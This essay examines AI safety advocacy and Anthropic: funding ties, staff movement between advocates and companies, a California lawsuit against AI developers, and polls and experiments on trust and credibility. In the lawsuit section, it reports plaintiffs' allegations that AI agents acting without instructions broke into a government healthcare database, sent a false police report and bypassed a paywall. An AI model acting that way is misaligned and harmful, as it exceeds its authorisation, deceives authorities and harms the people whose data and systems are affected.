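Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, often hears that other AI companies are worse. In her reply, *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), she calls Anthropic "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious". She argues that it does the same harm as any other developer of superintelligence. She says it also does harm by claiming that a careful company can build superintelligence safely, because this wins over people who might otherwise have opposed the whole project.

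Bonnie Meguid's work on political parties suggests a more self-interested reason, which is that an imitator can win over a rival's supporters when an open opponent cannot. A researcher who fears superintelligence is more likely to leave a safety institute for Anthropic than for Meta, and a worried senator may feel that meeting Amodei is enough. By contrast, OpenAI opposed Encode openly when it subpoenaed the group, which made the two easy to tell apart.

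The statement clearly distanced the Center from Anthropic on the day most people were likely to be reading about the company. It also gave reporters a story they could not get from Amodei, who had been supplying most of the warnings about AI.

The Center's choice of allies partly cancelled that gain. Its disapproval of Anthropic is now clear, but someone who sees the Center's name beside Beff Jezos's can't tell whether it wants AI to develop faster or slower. A company can also easily present criticism from both directions as evidence that it is being sensible.

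A more serious objection is that if the company that has moved furthest towards the advocates receives their harshest criticism, its rivals may decide there is no point in moving. The Center could answer that it criticised Anthropic for backtracking. That is a good defence of its criticism over the pause promise, but a weaker defence of a statement that mentions none of the company's costly decisions, such as holding back Mythos.

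The Center had less access to lose than some other advocates. It mostly publishes research and statements, and lends computing power to outside researchers. METR, by contrast, can examine a company's unreleased models and internal practices only if the company gives it access. The website lists about 90 of the signatories, and none is from METR.

### Who pays for AI safety

Hendrycks has said that some groups privately agreed with the statement but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. He named none, so nobody can check this, and he has an interest in suggesting that he has silent supporters. Some groups may instead have stayed away because they thought the verdict too harsh or disliked the other signatories. But a group afraid of losing money would be unlikely to say so in public, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against his claim.

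Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement mainly feared ridicule, so each new signature made the next one easier. Having many signatories gives less protection to a group that is worried about its donors, because a donor can still stop funding it however many others sign.

The sums involved make the worry plausible. Hiscott and Hendrycks say that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Los Angeles Times cites an estimate that nearly 600 employees each made more than $100 million from their stock options, for a total of at least roughly $60 billion. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety, they would give $600 million, 20 times Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Many employees have promised shares to charity, and the company has said it will match their donations.

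Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei listed among the company's costly acts in his reply to Calvin. If that means 5% of the whole company, the stock was worth about $75 billion at the share offering. However, this is a pledge rather than a grant, and much of the money may go to global health or other causes unrelated to AI.

OpenAI is a large donor too. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and held about a quarter of it after a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on medical research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. In December 2023, while the Superalignment team still existed, OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers working on the same problem as the team.

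Hiscott and Hendrycks describe money from Anthropic as roughly the field's sole source of funding. That is an exaggeration if it refers to 2026. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has been funded largely by a large cryptocurrency gift from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Still, the older donors are less separate from Anthropic than they look. The forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* is about the company's early backers. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Tallinn are also two of the field's main donors.

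The Center itself received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy and, in 2022, $6.5 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Bankman-Fried ran until it collapsed. It has still criticised Anthropic, so recipients of such money do not always stay quiet.

A donor can influence a field without threatening anybody. An institute might spend $10 million a year and get $6 million of it from people who own Anthropic shares. If they withdrew $2 million after the institute signed a hostile statement, it might have to dismiss a fifth of its staff. A careful director could decide not to sign even if no donor had said anything.

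A government order to stop training new models would probably make Anthropic's shares much less valuable, so an institute that relied on Anthropic's shareholders for money would threaten its own future income by campaigning for one. Donors also tend to support people who think as they do. Someone who made a fortune by building AI carefully would probably rather fund research on building it carefully than a campaign to stop.

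One argument for taking the money is that advocates need to pay for salaries and computing power, and the people most worried about AI are disproportionately people who got rich from it. Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety. In the forum discussion, he argued that Anthropic would have got started just as easily without his investment. If he is right, refusing to invest would have left safety groups with less money without making Anthropic any smaller. He also accepted that donors often can't tell whether a grant has done good or harm.

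Some of the money may reach Anthropic's critics. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. Critics would also be safer in a field with many wealthy donors who disagree with each other than in one with a single large foundation, even if all those donors had worked for the same company.

Conservative opponents of AI regulation worry about the same money for the opposite reason. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, complains that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed reporters at the Guardian and Fast Company. He thinks donations from Anthropic's backers make the public more frightened of AI, which helps the company obtain the rules it wants, whereas Hendrycks thinks the donations make advocates too timid. Both could be right if the money encourages people to warn about AI in general but discourages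 them from criticising Anthropic. Wilcox documents who gave the money, but doesn't show that it changed what any reporter wrote.

### Staff who change sides

Hiring connects the two sides almost as closely as money does. Anthropic recruited Hubinger from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had overseen Open Philanthropy's grants to many of the groups that now have to decide whether to criticise his employer. People have also moved the other way, including two of the statement's signatories, Geoffrey Irving and the former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger.

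This movement of staff gives advocates expertise they could not otherwise afford, and it gives companies employees who take the danger seriously. An advocate who attacks Anthropic may therefore be attacking old colleagues or a future employer. The Center has particular reason to care what Anthropic's staff think, because many of them signed the July letter on pacing. A statement calling their employer reckless might embolden those who already have doubts or make them defensive.

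Former employees can be a company's best-informed critics if they are free to speak. *What could be more topical on the EAF* repeats former employees' allegations that Anthropic's severance agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company. According to the post, Anthropic dropped the practice only after the public condemned OpenAI for doing the same.

Shaya Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, challenged the company in a December 2026 letter. Critics like Zarkesh and Coxon are harder to dismiss as uninformed than a mathematician or a novelist who signed the Center's statement. But people who leave and then speak out are a small and unusual group, and their letters can't show how many of the thousands who stayed agree with them.

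### The executives' warnings in court

Six days before the Center published its statement, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, and Sarah Gardner, a co-founder of the Heat Initiative, signed the statement, and both groups are plaintiffs. The lawsuit treats all five developers alike and, CBS News reported, aims to stop them.

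Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) builds much of its case from the executives' statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

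The quotations are an attempt to trap Anthropic with its own words. The least dramatic one may be the most useful legally. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A warning given to investors under securities law is harder to disown than an executive's old joke at a conference.

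The plaintiffs also allege that AI agents, acting without instructions, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These incidents matter because a court is more likely to act on harm that has occurred than on anyone's forecast.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff can use it to seek a court order but not damages, and must first show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat as such a loss, as long as the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit. The nonprofits must therefore show that these companies' conduct forced them to divert resources, and persuade a judge that a general law on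 business practices allows a court to halt an industry.

If the strategy works, it could discourage the candour that made it possible. Advocates spent years persuading executives to speak openly about the danger, and company lawyers may now advise those executives to stop. Anthropic can't go completely silent, because a listed company has to tell its shareholders about serious risks to the business. But the law requires much less disclosure from private companies, and it doesn't require any chief executive to give speeches about extinction.

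## What surveys and experiments show about trust in companies and advocates

AI chief executives would risk little public trust if they stopped giving speeches about extinction, because they have very little to lose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 24% of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies in September 2026. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

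Since 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have shared the leaders' worry while distrusting them. These views are compatible, because someone who believes a company head's warning that AI could kill everybody may think worse of him for building it.

Belief in the risk, trust in the companies and trust in the advocates can therefore change independently. Pollsters have measured the first two many times but have hardly ever measured trust in the advocates.

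### Belief in the danger

How worried the public looks depends on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac asked about human survival on its own, but extinction ranks low when people compare several dangers. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, a foundation that works on public communication about AI, extinction came last among AI concerns in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33%).

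The polls can't show how much of this worry came from company warnings, since the attack on Hugging Face and fears about jobs were in the news at the same time. Advocates can raise worry without the companies' help, at least in a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers to the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

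Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The survey had no comparison group, and it measured what people believed about AI, not what they thought of the speakers.

### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac asked about AI leaders in general, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses of every kind. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) compares AI companies with other institutions. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports whom people trust to make decisions about AI. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, reports a poll in which voters had to choose a company.

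| Pollster or publisher | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| Morning Consult | US adults, 2026 | Who can be trusted to use AI responsibly (yes minus no) | Schools and universities −3, AI companies −14, federal government −28 |
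| Washington AI Network | 1,501 US adults, 27–30 May 2026 | Trust to make decisions about AI | Independent scientists 54%, state governments 41%, Congress 36% |
| Veleonis | 1,566 registered voters, 2–4 May 2026 | Which of eight companies they most trust to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure, Google 10% |

AI companies are unpopular, but the federal government does worse in Morning Consult's comparison. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, yet 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. A company that wants to write its own rules can benefit from that distrust even if people don't like the company. When the Washington AI Network's pollsters asked whose judgement on AI regulation people trusted more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% weren't sure. Among people who used AI every day,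 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress.

The Washington AI Network also claims that "scientists are trusted. CEOs are not", but its figures for the two groups aren't comparable. The 54% for independent scientists includes people who trust them "a lot" or "some", while the 13% for AI chief executives includes only people who trust them "a lot". Since 34% said they did not trust the executives at all, the share who trust them "a lot" or "some" could be anywhere from 13% to 66%.

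Google led the Veleonis question about responsible development with 10%, which suggests that the public doesn't see safety as Anthropic's issue. Anything Anthropic gained from the Pentagon dispute two months earlier had not made it most voters' first choice. Dario Amodei's net rating was −33, better than Sam Altman's −51 but far below Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's −3.

Few Americans thought either main political party had an advantage in handling AI, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, conducted in March, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

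By Bonnie Meguid's reasoning, a large organisation can still take over an issue that nobody owns, provided people believe the organisation. In the invented River Party example, the challenger gained whenever fewer than a third of the voters who cared about the river trusted its larger rival. Quinnipiac's 24% is below that threshold, but it covers everyone polled, including people who don't care much about AI safety. Advocates depend more on senators, donors and researchers than on the public, and those groups may trust the companies far more than the public does.

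Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people think the executives mean their warnings. Reuters and Ipsos came closest in September, when they questioned 1,277 adults online over four days, finishing about a week after Amodei's first essay. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. While 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Many people evidently liked the proposal without concluding that the companies had done enough.

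Polls show little sign of a sudden change in opinion in September. The share of people telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September. Gallup found a clearer shift over the year, with trust in businesses to use AI responsibly falling from 31% to 27% overall and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

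There is even less evidence from after September. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) dates from 13 November, five days before the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic's safety claim, so it cannot show whether the attack affected trust. Its wording also differs from Quinnipiac's, so comparing the two questions cannot show a trend.

Amodei has called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He doubted that a publicity campaign could fix it, and he did not suggest that more warnings would help. He gave "actually curing cancer" as one of the few things that might. He was hoping for what Mark Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, which a company earns by being useful.

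### Trust in the advocates

The closest thing to a poll on trust in safety advocates was published by one, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists all did relatively well, while one respondent in five trusted nobody.

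The phrase "AI researchers at nonprofits" fits METR much better than ControlAI or PauseAI, which are campaign groups. Nonprofit researchers were also more trusted overall, but the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers just as much.

Trust in independent scientists is a poor substitute, because people distinguish between kinds of scientist. Researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents trusted AI scientists least, mainly because they feared that the work had dangerous unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. Safety researchers who warn of those consequences could face the same distrust, since the public may not know which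 AI scientists build the technology and which try to restrain it.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of respondents said independent experts should test AI for safety, according to Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation. METR does roughly this work, but support for independent testing is little evidence of trust in METR itself. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people outside Silicon Valley and Washington usually respond to the movement by asking, "Who are you guys?"

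So whether the companies have damaged or strengthened the advocates' credibility by adopting their language remains untested. To test this, a pollster would need to ask how credible people find named groups before and after a company took up their cause.

### Speaking against one's own interest

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read the same warning about AI from a chief executive, a professor or a campaigner and then rate the danger and the speaker. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments with headlines, for example, did not vary the speaker. But psychologists have studied how the source of a message affects people's response to it since the 1960s.

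In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave school pupils an argument for giving courts and prosecutors either more or less power. Some pupils thought it came from a prosecutor and others from a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, students read a speech criticising a company for polluting a river. They found it more convincing when they believed the speaker was sympathetic to business.

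Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found a similar effect in a 2018 experiment on climate change, where corrections of false claims worked best when they came from Republican politicians. When a statement doesn't seem to serve the speaker's interests, listeners tend to assume the speaker made it because it is true.

An AI executive's warning about AI should benefit from this effect only among listeners who think the warning hurts his interests. Suppose three people each think an executive is as likely to be sincere as insincere. They hear him warn that AI could cause extinction, and they differ only in how they think sincere and insincere executives behave. The percentages are invented.

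| Listener's theory | Sincere executives who would warn | Insincere executives who would warn | Belief that he is sincere, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings put off customers and invite regulation | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Warnings attract investors and favourable rules | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A sincere person would usually resign instead | 40% | 80% | 33% |

In the first row, the calculation is 80 / (80 + 10), or 89%. The second listener learns nothing about the executive, and the third comes to trust him less. None of the three is reasoning badly, but they disagree about what a warning does for a company, so repeating the warning won't make them agree.

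The first two theories both have some merit. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that executives who stress AI's power and dangers encourage the belief that safe development is a job for a handful of companies. That message is good for raising money but frightening to consumers, so the same speech can serve a company's interest with one audience and go against it with another.

A warning's credibility also depends on whose product it is about. In July 2026 Anthropic's executives were warning about the risks of open-weight models, which compete with the company's own. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that public fear "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor", according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, thought the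 same fears were real and widely shared. Bryan may be right about the models, but a warning about a rival's product lacks the extra credibility of a statement against interest. The warnings about Anthropic's own models in its share prospectus have a better claim to that credibility, though a listed company gets less credit for disclosures required by law.

### When one company is caught

If the public decided that one company's safety claims were false, other organisations could lose trust as well. Elsayed (2026) makes a related argument in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*. She compares companies' exaggeration of their AI use to greenwashing and argues that both erode trust when people discover them. Her paper is conceptual, so it proposes a mechanism to test but does not estimate the size of the effect.

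In a 2020 experiment, Wang, Ma and Bai found that people who learned of one brand's greenwashing became less willing to buy green products from other brands in the same industry. In 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, after the company had spent years advertising "clean diesel". Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that other German carmakers lost roughly 100,000 sales in the United States because of the scandal, worth about $5 billion. BMW and Mercedes-Benz lost more from sharing Volkswagen's nationality than they gained from customers who abandoned Volkswagen.

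The harm fell on companies that buyers placed in the same category as the offender. If people think of Anthropic as one AI company among several, a scandal over its safety claims would mostly hurt OpenAI and Google. If they think of it as part of the safety movement, the scandal could also hurt METR or the Center for AI Safety. That possibility gives advocates a practical reason to criticise Anthropic before anyone else does. Nobody has measured which category the public uses, and the Veleonis survey suggests that many people have no firm view of the company.

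### Radical groups and moderate ones

Campaigners who want a complete stop to AI development sometimes hope their position makes smaller demands look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea, known as the radical flank effect, in 2022. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but what they read about a second group in the same movement varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

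In the experiments, a radical agenda by itself did not make a milder proposal more popular. ControlAI and PauseAI have a radical agenda but use peaceful tactics, so the experiments give little reason to think that their calls for a ban have this effect.

Studies outside the laboratory give less clear evidence. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and afterwards, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose by about three percentage points. They had no comparison group, but the people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were also the ones whose support for Friends of the Earth grew. In 1984 Herbert Haines showed that donations to moderate civil rights organisations in the United States had grown in the 1960s as more radical ones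 became prominent.

The nearest equivalent to radical tactics in the AI debate came from an individual. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Transformer reports that he had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. The contrast effect depends on people telling two groups apart, and the public may not have distinguished PauseAI from a man who had used its chat group.

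The Center for AI Safety had earlier acted as if such associations did harm. It parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the language.

The effect could also benefit a company that campaigners don't want to help. If the public sees Anthropic as the moderate wing of the safety movement, radical groups may be making the company more acceptable.

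### Finding other messengers

Some advocates have responded to their closeness to the companies by looking for supporters with no ties to the companies or the advocates. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, described the problem with this closeness in a survey of 17 AI safety experts. He said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in the same survey that outsiders find it hard to trust the movement's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as seeking power.

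The movement's public following is still small. Transformer reported that a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the political group Humans First, argues that safety advocates can't match the industry's money unless they join people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, calls these subjects "side roads" to the risk of extinction. Singh's organisation runs an eight-week programme for online video makers, so that audiences hear the argument from someone they already follow.

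Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) support this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, arguing that extinction messages have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the messages contain nothing about people's own lives. They work in communications and advocacy, so they are recommending a kind of campaign they also practise.

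Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would be a mistake. He believes the advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. It might also win laws on data centres or child safety without addressing extinction risk. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what the laws contain.

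The polls partly support each side. In the Associated Press and NORC survey, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A coalition would therefore not have to persuade its members to care about both. But Seismic's ranking suggests that a coalition forced to choose would drop extinction first.

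Safety advocates could also become less distinctive if they broaden their message. Trade unions already campaign on jobs, and Common Sense Media was working on children's technology long before MIRI took an interest in the public. The safety groups would be arriving late and asking audiences to trust them on issues where other groups are already established.

MIRI has nevertheless turned to mass persuasion after decades of treating it as a distraction. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the following month. If the older experiments on persuasion apply to AI, the best new messengers would be people who stand to lose if others heed their warnings. An electrician who builds data centres but wants to slow their construction would be harder to accuse of self-interest than a chief executive who owns shares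 in an AI company, or an institute that raises money by warning about extinction.
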